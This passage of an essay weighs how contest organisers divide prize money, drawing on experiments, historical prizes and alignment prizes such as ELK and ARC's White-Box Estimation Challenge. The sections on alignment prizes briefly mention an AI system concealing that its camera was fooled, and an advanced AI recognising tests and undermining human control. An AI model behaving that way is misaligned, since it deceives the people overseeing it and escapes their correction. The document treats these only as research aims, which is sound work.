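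A funder can also divide money over time within one contest. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) compared small prizes awarded repeatedly with one large prize that also counted earlier performance. The large prize drew more effort, as the paper's model predicted, but the difference was smaller than expected. With repeated prizes, people who had lost the first round then worked harder than winners who had made the same effort in that round, which Klein and Schmutzler call a revenge effect. With one cumulative prize, being behind intimidated people instead.

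Progress prizes therefore probably reduce the effort a funder gets from teams, but by less than theory suggests. They should work best if each stage starts afresh, so that losing in the first month doesn't hurt a team's chance of winning in the second. A funder can easily arrange this for separate tasks but not for one long proof, where the team that leads after a month keeps its results.

### How rivals affect ordinary and top competitors

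Two large studies of software contests looked at the number of competitors rather than how the prize money was divided. They are relevant because more prizes tend to attract more people. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) studied 2,775 people in 755 algorithm-writing contests in which the organiser assigned competitors to groups at random. Most people performed worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled performed better.

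Moldovanu and Sela's model predicts this pattern. With a single $1 prize, linear costs and abilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, an entrant of ability a makes an effort of a²/2 against one rival and 2a³/3 against two, so a second rival raises effort only for entrants with ability above 0.75. Able entrants who could expect to beat one rival comfortably have to work harder against two, while weaker entrants' already poor chances get worse, so they try less.

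The result supports one of the theory's more surprising assumptions, that competition makes the best people work harder while discouraging the rest. However, the coders in these contests could judge their own strength well because they had ratings from many earlier competitions. Someone entering their first alignment contest may not know whether they are strong enough that more rivals should make them work harder.

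*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 software contests and found that extra competitors mainly reduced effort when a problem's solution was fairly predictable. For more uncertain problems, extra competitors improved overall performance, because the greater chance that somebody would find an exceptional solution outweighed the lost effort.

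Many open problems in alignment are far more uncertain than a software module. That uncertainty favours having more entrants and, to the extent that several prizes attract more people, dividing the money. But an exceptional entry helps the funder only if the judges notice it. Software contests usually have tests that show whether a program works. If a panel picks among proposals almost at random, doubling the number of entries adds reading but hardly improves the one it chooses.

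### Which schedule did better

The table covers the experiments that compared prize schedules for the same kind of contest. Which schedule did better in a study can depend on the measure used.

| Study | Schedule that did better | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Gelber, scores known | Five declining prizes over one | Mazes solved, especially by the weaker half |
| Freeman and Gelber, scores unknown | No clear difference between five prizes and one | Mazes solved |
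| Cason and colleagues (2010) | Proportional shares over one prize | Entry and total achievement |
| Cason and colleagues (2020) | One prize over proportional shares | Effort |
| Graff Zivin and Lyons | One prize over ten declining prizes | Novelty |
| Graff Zivin and Lyons | No clear difference | Number of submissions and overall quality |
| Bol and colleagues | One prize over ten equal prizes | Average novelty, creativity and effort |
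| Bol and colleagues | Ten equal prizes over one | Participation and number of ideas |
| Hofstetter and colleagues, first contest | One prize over twenty | Quality of ideas |
| Hofstetter and colleagues, second contest | Twenty prizes over one | Quality of ideas and share of people returning |
| Klein and Schmutzler | One large cumulative prize over repeated small ones | Effort |

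## What historical inducement prizes show about the division of money

Sponsors announce inducement prizes in advance to get people to do the work. Historical prizes put far more at stake than an experiment can, sometimes years of work and tens of millions of dollars. But most sponsors divided the money in only one way, so nobody knows what the same entrants would have done under a different division. The record also favours successes, because sponsors publicise the prizes that were won and say little about those that expired.

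| Contest | How the sponsor divided the money | Entrants | What it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude Act, 1714 | £10,000, £15,000 or £20,000, depending on accuracy | Open to anyone | £23,065 to John Harrison, in stages |
| Royal Agricultural Society of England, 1839–1939 | Many small prizes and medals | 15,032 entries | 1,986 awards |
| DARPA driving contest, 2004 | $1 million to the winner | 106 teams | Nothing |
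| DARPA driving contest, 2005 | $2 million to the winner | 195 teams | $2 million |
| DARPA driving contest, 2007 | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | 89 teams | $3.5 million |
| Ansari XPRIZE, 1996–2004 | $10 million to the winner | 26 teams | $10 million |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE, 2007–2018 | $20 million, $5 million and $5 million in bonuses | About 30 teams | About $6 million, for partial progress |
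| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | $1 million, plus $50,000 a year until somebody won it | Over 40,000 teams | $1.1 million |
| DARPA AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | 90 teams, cut to seven | $8.5 million |

### Three sums for longitude

In 1714 the British Parliament offered money for a method of finding a ship's longitude, its east–west position at sea. The prize was £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree, and £20,000 for half a degree. These threshold prizes resemble the price curve that Zanolini and Le recommend, but they have only three steps. An inventor would gain £5,000 by cutting the error from two thirds of a degree to half a degree, and nothing by cutting it further.

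Interim payments probably mattered more than the three tiers. The Act let its commissioners spend up to £2,000 on trying out promising ideas, and from 1737 they paid the clockmaker John Harrison in instalments totalling £4,315. Harrison spent decades on three large sea clocks, none of which won a reward, before building a watch that worked. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764 it gave the longitude to within about ten miles, far better than the top standard required. A craftsman without a fortune probably could not have worked that long for a single payment at the end.

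Harrison received £10,000 in 1765, after explaining how the watch worked, and Parliament voted him another £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) mentions an acrimonious dispute over the conditions of the award. The Act required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and the commissioners doubted that one watch met this condition until other makers could copy it. Dividing the money by accuracy did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as a method.

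Parliament also paid £3,000 to the widow of the astronomer Tobias Mayer, whose tables of the moon's motion made a rival method workable. This was not one of the three sums in the Act. Navigators used both methods for decades, so a winner-take-all rule would have left one useful result unrewarded.

### One prize, then three

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, changed its prize schedule between similar contests. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a 142-mile desert course fastest, with a limit of ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best got stuck after about seven miles. DARPA repeated the contest in 2005 on a new course and doubled the prize, but still paid only the winner. Five vehicles finished. Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours, and one from Carnegie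 Mellon University took 11 minutes longer and earned nothing.

In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to mock city streets with traffic. Six vehicles finished, and DARPA paid the top three. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000.

The fall in applications from 195 to 89 between the second contest and the third is not good evidence that the extra prizes deterred teams, because city driving was a much harder task. DARPA also lowered the cost of entering for 11 teams by giving them up to $1 million each for development before the race. It kept the first prize at $2 million and added $1.5 million below it, rather than dividing a fixed purse. Halving the gap between first and second place should in theory have weakened the leaders' incentive, yet both leading universities came back. The comparison shows only that a second prize would have paid a very good runner-up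 in 2005.

The 2004 failure is more informative about unclaimed prizes. Applications rose by 84% the following year, so the lack of a payout did not deter applicants, although the larger prize and the publicity must have helped.

DARPA used three prizes again for its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software. CyberScoop reported in *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery and patching* that Team Atlanta won $4 million in the 2025 final, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million, a split of about 47/35/18. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could show their systems at work in critical infrastructure, such as hospitals.

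The competition as a whole divided its money much more evenly than the final did. A year before the final, DARPA had paid $2 million to each of the seven teams that qualified for it, a large version of the finalist payments described earlier. Over the two rounds, the winner received $6 million of $22.5 million, or 27%, and the teams that finished fourth to seventh received $2 million each. Four AI companies also each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models, along with other support, which lowered the cost of competing regardless of a team's chance of winning.

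The seven systems together found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 61%. DARPA wanted software developers to use the systems and arranged for all seven to become open source. A sponsor that can use seven results has good reason to pay more than one team. However, DARPA never ran the contest with a single prize, so nobody can tell whether the leading system would have been better under one.

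### A prize for space and a prize for the moon

The XPRIZE Foundation, an American organisation that runs large prize contests, offered the whole $10 million Ansari XPRIZE to one winner. To win, a privately funded team had to fly a craft able to carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres, twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne met these conditions in October 2004. Its backer, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had spent more than twice the prize money.

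The 26 teams together spent over $100 million, more than ten times the purse, according to Brunt and colleagues. The teams must have wanted other things, such as fame or a business in space tourism, or badly overestimated their chances. Either way, splitting the $10 million 70/30 seems unlikely to have changed much for a team like Allen's, which could not recover its costs even by winning.

The XPRIZE Foundation divided the $30 million Google Lunar XPRIZE into several parts. The first private team to land on the moon, travel 500 metres and send back video would receive $20 million, and the second $5 million. Another $5 million was available for extra feats such as surviving a lunar night. The organisers extended the deadline repeatedly, from 2012 to March 2018, but no team launched in time.

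A second prize encourages weaker teams only if it covers enough of their costs. SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, eventually spent about $100 million on its mission. A $5 million second prize would have covered about 5% of that, so it could hardly have persuaded anybody to continue after losing the race. The $20 million first prize was also too small, since it would have covered only about 20%.

In 2015 the organisers paid $5.25 million in progress prizes to five teams that had built and tested landing systems, vehicles or cameras. The main prize would not have rewarded this hardware. Two of the five, Astrobotic and the Japanese team behind the company ispace, launched landers in the 2020s, though their first attempts failed. SpaceIL crashed a lander on the moon in 2019, and the foundation gave it $1 million for the attempt.

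The difference in difficulty between these two contests explains, much better than the division of money does, why the single prize worked and the divided one failed. Reaching the edge of space for a few minutes takes a small fraction of the energy and money needed to land on the moon.

### Progress prizes and merging teams at Netflix

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings with 10% less error than the company's own program. Each year until somebody reached that target, the leading team could win $50,000 if it had improved on the previous best by at least 1%. Winners of either prize had to publish their methods and license them to Netflix.

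| Prize | Amount | Total improvement over Netflix's program |
|---|---|---|
| Progress prize, 2007 | $50,000 | 8.43% |
| Progress prize, 2008 | $50,000 | 9.44% |
| Main prize, 2009 | $1,000,000 | 10.06% |

Netflix paid a $50,000 progress prize for the first 8.43 percentage points of improvement in accuracy and $1 million for the last 0.62. The comparison is a little unfair, because most teams entered for the $1 million and might have ignored a contest that offered only $50,000. Still, the progress prizes got the early methods published while other teams could build on them. They also paid for most of what Netflix used. The company put two algorithms from the 2007 winners into its service but never adopted the complete 2009 program, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work.

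The single main prize also encouraged teams to merge. Averaging the predictions of different programs usually reduces the error, so rivals could do better together than alone. The 2008 winner combined two teams, and the 2009 winner added a third. When this group passed 10% in June 2009, the rules gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Many of the remaining leaders merged as The Ensemble and matched the winner's 10.06% on the final test, but they received nothing because they had submitted 20 minutes later.

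A tiered schedule would have made these mergers more expensive. If Netflix had split the million 60/30/10, the two leading teams could have collected $900,000 between them by staying apart, but only $600,000 by merging and taking first place. Under a single prize, merging did not reduce the total they could win. When combining methods improves results, a funder therefore has a reason to keep one main prize and let the winners divide it. This reason is weaker for work such as proposals, where combining two entries does not reliably improve on either.

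### When the judges pay nobody

In 2020 XPRIZE launched Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million contest to make convincing substitutes for chicken breasts and fish fillets. It offered $7 million, $2 million and $1 million to the top three teams, $2 million for a cheaper way of growing animal cells, and $3 million to be shared among participants. In 2024 six finalists took their products to Abu Dhabi for judging, and the judges awarded none of the three main prizes.

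Four finalists objected publicly, AgFunderNews reported in *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize*. They said the rules promised the money to the three highest-scoring entries once entries had met every pass-or-fail test, and that all the tests had been met. A judge replied that no team had reached the minimum score. One contestant answered that the published guidelines contained no minimum score. XPRIZE pointed out that its documents gave the judges complete discretion to name no winner, and said this had happened before.

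The finalists had treated the contest as a rank prize, in which somebody must win, but the organisers treated it as a threshold prize. Having three tiers did not protect the entrants from this, because a single decision cancelled all three.

A rough calculation shows that doubt about whether the sponsor will pay can outweigh the benefit of splitting the prize. Suppose six equal finalists have square-root utility and no other money. If payment is certain, a place in the final is worth about $711,000 under the 70/20/10 split and about $278,000 under a single $10 million prize. If there is a 50% chance that the judges will pay nobody, the value under the split falls by three quarters, to about $178,000. Entrants would prefer a guaranteed single prize whenever they put the chance of payment under the split below about 62%. A sponsor who wants to reassure cautious people should therefore decide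 whether to guarantee the money before deciding how many places to pay.

The teams also lost more than the prize money in the dispute. One contestant told AgFunderNews that many had diverted resources to products that were designed for the contest and not ready to sell. Other teams had left earlier, when a rule change gave the main sponsor 90 days to decide whether to invest in a team before anyone else could. Most of those that dropped out in early 2023 were companies that needed investors, so the rule change probably affected which teams reached the final more than the prize schedule did.

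### The ARC Prize, unclaimed and then won

The ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, rewards programs that solve visual puzzles after seeing a few examples. Its sponsor promised a grand prize for scoring 85% on puzzles that entrants could not see in advance. For the first contest, ARC Prize (2024) reported 1,430 teams and a best score of 55.5%. The second contest used harder puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,455 teams and a best score of 24%. Nobody won the grand prize in either contest, and the number of teams hardly changed.

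The organisers still paid $137,500 each year. The top two scores earned $25,000 and $10,000, and the next three earned $5,000 each. The top three papers earned $50,000, $20,000 and $5,000, and five runners-up earned $2,500 each. More of the money therefore went to explanations than to scores, which rewarded work that a ranking by score would have undervalued. The best paper of 2025 described a tiny network that scored about 8% on the harder puzzles. That score would have placed roughly fourth and earned $5,000 instead of $50,000. According to ARC Prize's list of winners, the top-scoring team used components based on the same network.

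Winners had to publish their code, and the effect of this rule depended on how much a team's secrets were worth. MindsAI had the best score in 2024 but kept its code private and gave up the $25,000 first prize, which went to the ARChitects, who published theirs. In 2025 a team called NVARC built on the ARChitects' method and beat them, 24% to 17%. MindsAI published its code that year and came third. The sponsor succeeded because the field moved forward. The ARChitects received $10,000 for second place, so publishing may have cost them $15,000, a small loss compared with the reputation they gained.

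For 2026 the organisers offered $2 million in three tracks and spread the money more widely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* listed eight prizes, from $75,000 down to $15,000, for the best scores on the puzzles left over from 2025. It also listed a $275,000 grand prize for the best written explanation of a solution and $150,000 for the first solution to reach 85%. What appears to be an earlier version of the page offered $425,000 for the top score and a total of $75,000 for the other four ranked prizes. The change cut first place from 85% of the ranked prize money to 27% and made the prize for the best explanation, rather than the one for the top score, the largest single payment.

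The results came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% and shared the $150,000. The published rule had promised the money to the first team to do so, but entrants' official scores on the hidden puzzles are only released at the end, which may be why the organisers split it. ARC Prize had reserved the right to "issue more or fewer awards", much as XPRIZE had. Entrants are unlikely to resent a sponsor for using that discretion to pay more of them.

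EconoTimes reported in *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) that Yi-Chia Chen had the best score, 91.25%, and also won the grand prize. Chen collected about $450,000 of the nearly $1 million that the organisers paid across all tracks. One person could win several prizes because they rewarded overlapping strengths, even though the schedule looked fairly flat. A funder who wants many recipients would have to cap what each can win and stop entrants from using false names to evade the cap.

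Freely available AI models improved enormously during the year, so the new schedule can't be credited with the jump from 24% to 91%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the contest's public leaderboard by adapting one such model, and attributes the result to many complementary choices, none of them decisive. The number of teams rose to 8,466 across two competitions, and the number of papers rose from 90 to 708. But the prize money had also doubled, there was a new type of puzzle, and AI agents had made entries much easier to produce, so the effect of dividing the money cannot be isolated.

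The new puzzles, which resemble small video games with no stated rules, also had progress prizes. ARC Prize (2026) gave $37,500 to the three best open-source entries in June and invited everyone to copy and improve them. Tufa Labs came first in June and won again at the end, with 73%, even though it had published its entry halfway through. A $700,000 grand prize for these puzzles is still unclaimed.

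### A century of farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England ran so many contests that economists can compare them statistically. From 1839 it offered prizes for farm machinery at its annual show, and it varied their number and size from year to year. In a given year it might offer £50 for the best steam engine and £25 for the best drainage plough. Brunt and colleagues collected the records up to 1939.

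The study sorted the machines into twelve categories and related the number of entrants in each to the prizes that the society had announced a year before. It compared each category with itself over time, after allowing for the category's long-run trend and for anything that affected all categories in a given year. The results could still mislead if the society put its prizes where inventors were already busy. Those from 1856 to 1872 are the most trustworthy, because the society then rotated prizes among three groups of machines in an order fixed in 1855, regardless of which group was fashionable.

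| Change in the prizes announced | Effect on entries, 1839–1939 | Effect on entries, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Total prize money doubles | +7% | +12% |
| Number of money prizes doubles, average size unchanged | +23% | +22% |
| Average size doubles, number unchanged | −4% | No change |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +144% |

Inventors responded to the number of prizes but not to their size. Together, the second and third rows imply that splitting the same money into twice as many prizes, each half as large, would raise entries by about a quarter. This is the best historical evidence for dividing a purse, but many of the society's prizes were for different machines, so an extra one often gave inventors a new target rather than a second place in the same ranking. The finding therefore supports separate prizes for separate problems more clearly than it supports a 60/30/10 split.

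Brunt and colleagues also counted patents, because more entries do not necessarily mean more invention. Over the whole century, they found no clear effect of prizes on patents. In the rotation years, doubling the money raised patents by less than 1%, while a gold medal raised them by 12% to 16%. They could not tell whether the number or the size of the money prizes mattered for patents. As in the experiment by Bol and colleagues, the evidence that many prizes help is much stronger for participation than for quality.

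Part of any increase could come from inventors who switched from other machines. The 2011 paper found no sign that prizes made inventors switch categories, and concluded that switching could not explain the increase. The published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), is more cautious and concludes that switching explains part of it.

The money prizes were small, averaging about a third of the price of a winning machine. Manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winners did not recover their expenses. Winners did gain the society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers. This helps explain why a modest second prize could attract entrants, and it means that the results may not carry over to a sponsor whose approval would not help winners sell anything.

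Prestige can be harder to divide than cash. The society announced only 16 gold medals in the years with surviving schedules and awarded 13. It announced 205 silver medals and awarded 498, many of them as retroactive prizes for work finished without any promise of money or a medal. An extra silver medal in the schedule raised entries by about 9%, compared with 53% for a gold. Rarity may not explain the difference, because the society also tended to offer more money alongside gold medals. Once Brunt and colleagues allow for this, the effect of gold on entries over the century is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate for the rotation years must also rest on very few medals.

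The society sometimes withheld a prize without ending the contest. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that tied cut corn into sheaves. After a field trial, the judges decided that none of the entries worked well enough, so they kept the competition open and gave the medal to an improved machine the following year. Entrants who had come close still had a chance to be rewarded for their work, unlike the finalists of Feed the Next Billion.

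Judging cost the society far more than the prizes did. In 1878 it put the cost of its trials at £2,000 a year, about ten times the average annual prize money on offer over the century. Cost was a major reason it later held fewer competitions. Adding places to an existing ranking would have cost little extra, but adding a new type of machine meant another set of field trials.

None of these records include the people who never entered. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes given by another British body, the Royal Society of Arts, between 1750 and 1850, finds that inventors of commercially valuable things usually took out patents and bypassed the prizes, which that society at first refused to give for patented inventions. The agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize, so it probably lost fewer of the best. MindsAI faced a similar choice in 2024 and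 chose secrecy over a $25,000 first prize, and splitting that prize among more teams would only have made the offer worse.

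## What alignment prizes have paid for, 2017 to 2026

Alignment prizes have mostly been smaller than the historical ones, and their organisers have published little about how valuable the winning work was. But they have usually announced how many people entered and how much they paid. The amounts paid sometimes differed greatly from the advertised schedule.

### Several judged prizes in each round

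The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019, and its judges paid several people in each round. The figures in the first three columns below come from a summary on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish.

| Round | Entries | People paid | Money paid | Money paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| Second | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
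| Third | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| All four | 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $606 |

The summary puts the total at $50,000, but its own figures for the rounds add up to $60,000.

Entries fell by three quarters while the money paid per entry rose more than fivefold. Entrants couldn't know in advance how few rivals they would have, but by the fourth round anyone who followed the prize could have guessed that their chances were good. So the amount of prize money probably wasn't what kept people away. According to LessWrong, the prize also lacked prestige and took too much of the organisers' time to run. Dividing the money differently would not have solved either problem.

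The time needed to enter may have been a third problem. In a discussion of the prize, one reader said that every winner so far seemed either to work on alignment full-time or to have enough financial support to do so. The reader had a job and had not entered because a winning entry would have taken about a month. They suggested smaller prizes for good attempts that didn't succeed.

One winner partly disagreed, having developed the winning idea in five to ten hours a week over a few months, alongside coursework and an unrelated research project. If "a few months" means about 12 weeks, that is 60 to 120 hours. The third round's average of $833 per entry would then come to between $7 and $14 an hour, so few people would do this for the money.

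Another person in the discussion concluded that a prize for the best work was not the best use of the money. They argued that beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes contest, so a flatter subsidy for study and mentoring might be better. This fits the theory of entry described earlier, but the evidence is only a handful of comments. The winner suggested surveying the applicants, which would have provided much better evidence.

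### Paying every proposal that meets a standard

In January and February 2022, ARC ran a contest on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI system predicts what a security camera will show and can tell that a burglar has fed the camera a fake picture. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system answer honestly when asked whether the building is safe, even though the picture looks normal.

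*Prizes for ELK proposals* set out the terms of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest. A proposal earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample published so far, so that ARC needed a new one to defeat it. It earned $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to defeat it. ARC could also pay sums in between. These were threshold prizes with no limit on the number of winners. If all 197 proposals had met the lower standard, ARC would have owed at least $985,000.

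ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Up to 28% of the proposals earned something, and the largest prize was about 7% of the total. The rules allowed prizes to vary tenfold, from $5,000 to $50,000, but nobody received the maximum and the payouts were fairly flat.

Entrants could send ARC a rough outline and, if ARC had time, hear whether the idea was likely to qualify. Someone with a poor idea could then stop after a few hours of work. This early feedback may help cautious entrants as much as splitting the prize money, though it takes up experts' time.

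The standard rose during the contest because each time the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a new counterexample, later proposals had to survive it too. ARC reported in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it awarded $70,000 for the 30 proposals it received before 14 January, an average of about $2,300 each. If the final total includes this money, the other 167 proposals earned an average of about $1,200 each. The rising standard could explain the difference, but so could the early entrants, who may already have known ARC's work well.

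ARC also discouraged people from submitting many weak ideas. Someone with several proposals would receive at least the largest prize any one of them deserved, but perhaps not much more. The rule works only if each person enters under one name.

A major purpose of the ELK contest was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute, so ARC was willing to pay for ideas it had already had. In 2026, ARC described its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central" to its research than its new contest. That seems a fair description of the ELK prizes, which did not produce a solution but got many people to work through a difficult problem and its counterexamples. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 in the first round, now works at ARC and helps organise its 2026 contest. He might well have joined ARC without the prizes, and there is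 no published count of how many other entrants went on to do alignment research.

### Rewarding work that already exists

Before judging any ELK entries, ARC gave four people prizes for ideas they had already proposed: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It then published counterexamples to their proposals, which new entrants had to overcome.

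Retroactive prizes can encourage people to publish their next idea early, if they expect a funder to reward it later, though they can't increase effort on work that is already finished. The four prizes also gave newcomers examples of work that ARC valued and the reasons that work fell short. At $11,000 in total, they were a cheap way to explain ARC's standard. In 2026, Max Harms used retroactive prizes more broadly, for work on corrigibility, which is an AI system's property of letting people correct it or shut it down.

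Retroactive prizes are much less risky for the funder than inducement prizes, because the funder can read the work before deciding what to pay. The researcher carries more of the risk, since nobody has promised them anything. Retroactive prizes are therefore unlikely to persuade someone without savings to take a month off work, unless a funder awards them so regularly that people can rely on them.

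### Large prizes that nobody won

Language models usually do better on a task as they get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, paid for tests on which larger models do worse. One winning test asked a model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", apparently because they had memorised the saying.

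The organisers offered one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000, and set a standard for each level. They received more than 80 different tests and awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, but no second prizes and no grand prize. Every winner therefore received the same $5,000, for a total of $55,000, or 22% of the advertised $250,000.

The advertised prize money came to about $3,100 for each of the 80 entries, but the amount paid averaged less than $700. The announced prize spread is a poor guide to entrants' incentives when the largest prizes may go unpaid. Only people who thought they had a chance of meeting the higher standards had reason to care about those prizes.

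The organisers said they had found interesting tests of practical problems, but not the robust and important long-term problem that would have justified the grand prize. They also used the contest's two rounds to improve the entries. The first round drew 43 tests, of which four won. The organisers told many of the other entrants what was wrong with their tests and invited them to resubmit revised versions. Seven more tests won in the second round, and two first-round winners used it to improve their tests. For a collection of test cases, giving feedback and holding a second round is probably better than judging everything once, because a good idea with faulty examples is easy to repair.

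Later results support the organisers' decision to withhold the larger prizes. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the eleven winning tests on a model trained with about five times as much computing as those in the contest. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four tests. On six, it fell and then recovered in the largest models, and on one it improved. If the organisers had paid $100,000 for one of those six, most of the money would have gone to a problem that appeared to go away as models grew.

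The tests still had some use, since a failure that appears only in models of a certain size can harm the people who use those models. But readers found weaknesses in some tests soon after the organisers announced the winners. In a logic test, the right answer was always "yes", so a model could get full marks without understanding anything. In another test, a newer model solved a sample question once a reader changed a capital letter to lower case. A funder that pays for test cases might do well to withhold some of the money until other people have looked for flaws in the tests.

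In 2022 and 2023, the AI Alignment Awards offered large prizes for work on corrigibility and on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns the wrong goal from its training and pursues it competently in new situations. One critic of the panel looked up the four judges' publications and found only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference. Another worried that established researchers would distrust large sums awarded on subjective criteria by a small, close-knit group.

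The organisers replied that they had chosen judges from the few people who had thought hard about these two problems, and that the contest was not mainly for established researchers. They agreed that measurable criteria and a more varied panel would be better in principle, but thought the problems were still too vague to measure. Both sides had a point. A judge who understands corrigibility is more likely to recognise a good idea about it, but an outsider who doesn't trust the panel will think winning is down to luck and stay out, whether the contest pays one winner or ten.

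Martian, an AI company, has announced a $1 million prize for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Given how the Inverse Scaling Prize paid out, entrants would be wise to ask how the money will be split and which parts might go unpaid.

### Estimating what a neural network does on average

ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge (2026) pays mainly for a score that a computer can measure. Entrants receive small neural networks whose weights (the numbers that determine how a network behaves) are random. They write a program that predicts, from the weights, the average output of each neuron in the last layer when the network is fed random noise millions of times. In the first prize-paying phase, each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons.

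The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network many times and averaging the results. But AIcrowd, the contest platform running the challenge with ARC, limits entrants to about 1/15,000 of the arithmetic operations it used to produce the reference answers. ARC hopes that entrants will find ways to calculate the averages directly from the weights, much as someone can work out that the total of two dice averages seven without rolling them. ARC calls such methods mechanistic, but any method can win.

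ARC ultimately wants to know whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing the system on many inputs might not reveal this, because the situation may be rare or the system may recognise the test. Working out the answer from the system's weights could work better, but nobody can yet do this reliably even for random networks with many layers, so ARC started with those.

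AIcrowd scores each program by its squared error, with a discount for using less than the full computing budget. The final ranking uses new networks that no entrant has seen. If two programs' scores are too close to separate, AIcrowd generates more networks and tests both programs again, which takes little effort and reduces luck in judging.

The money has the same proportions in both phases, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) shows.

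| Prize | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Second-best score | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third-best score | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |

With ten serious entrants, evenly spread abilities and linear costs, this division of the score prizes draws about 89% as much total effort as winner-take-all would. It also discourages mergers, because the two strongest teams in Phase 2 could win $70,000 separately but only $50,000 together. Splitting the Netflix Prize would also have discouraged mergers.

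AIcrowd also offers community prizes, typically $500 to $5,000, for things like useful feedback and public write-ups. These reward people who help the contest without placing near the top.

### One prize for the score and another for the idea

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards the contribution prize at its own discretion to the method that most improves its understanding. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants, careful performance optimisation and opaque AI-written code, though all of these can raise a score. ARC expects to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and award the prize to the entry whose new mechanistic ideas improved performance the most.

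Entrants can use AI freely but must be open about it. If they don't fully understand why their code works, they should label their explanation as a guess. ARC warns that it may skip an entry whose write-up makes doubtful claims too confidently. This gives entrants a reason to be honest about AI-written explanations, but only if the judges can spot doubtful claims.

Entrants responded to both kinds of prize. A participant who writes as jamesrahenry surveyed the published methods in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, which was updated in August (jamesrahenry, 2026). Team Puffi submitted one program built for the leaderboard and one mechanistic program. The mechanistic program's score was about 18 times worse, so it could not have won a score prize. But in the team's own tests on 32-layer networks, it had 77% less error than the earlier ARC method it started from, and it is close to what ARC says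 it wants.

Another entrant, trim_qewas, finished in the middle of the leaderboard but wrote up a way to find the most an idea could improve a program's score. The method replaces one quantity inside a working program with its true value and measures how much the score rises. If even the true value doesn't help enough, there is no need to work on estimating it better. trim_qewas used this method to rule out 54 families of methods. People competing only for rank have reason to keep negative results like these to themselves.

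### What entrants shared and what they kept secret

The survey includes some direct evidence that entrants in an alignment contest kept their methods secret. One entrant reported that 864 of the 1,405 graded submissions they examined scored better than their own, and that nearly all of those 864 had no published explanation. Some published write-ups were also incomplete. According to the census, jamesrahenry's omitted one method while the competition was still running. The survey attributes the secrecy to prizes for scores, which reward entrants for staying silent, and says that prizes for contributions reward publishing.

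That is plausible, but the silence could have other causes. Writing a report takes days, and many of the 864 submissions were probably small variations from a few teams, since each team could submit up to 50 times a day. Some entrants may have had nothing to explain. One wrote afterwards that AI tools had done most of the work and described themselves as having been "kind of worthless" in Phase 1.

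Other entrants shared a good deal of their work while they were still competing. Midway through the contest, one published data on the networks' true behaviour, which at least three teams used to check their methods. Another, pranay212, combined a technique from Team SOX with a different way of choosing test inputs. The resulting program had 29% less error than the best one published until then, before any discount for saving computation. But at least three teams had separately built the same set of 66,048 test inputs, so earlier sharing could have saved some of them the work.

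Winners must release their code under an open-source licence or forfeit the prize to the next eligible team, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*. The winning methods therefore become public only at the end, too late for rivals to use them during the contest. A team that finishes fourth doesn't have to release its code.

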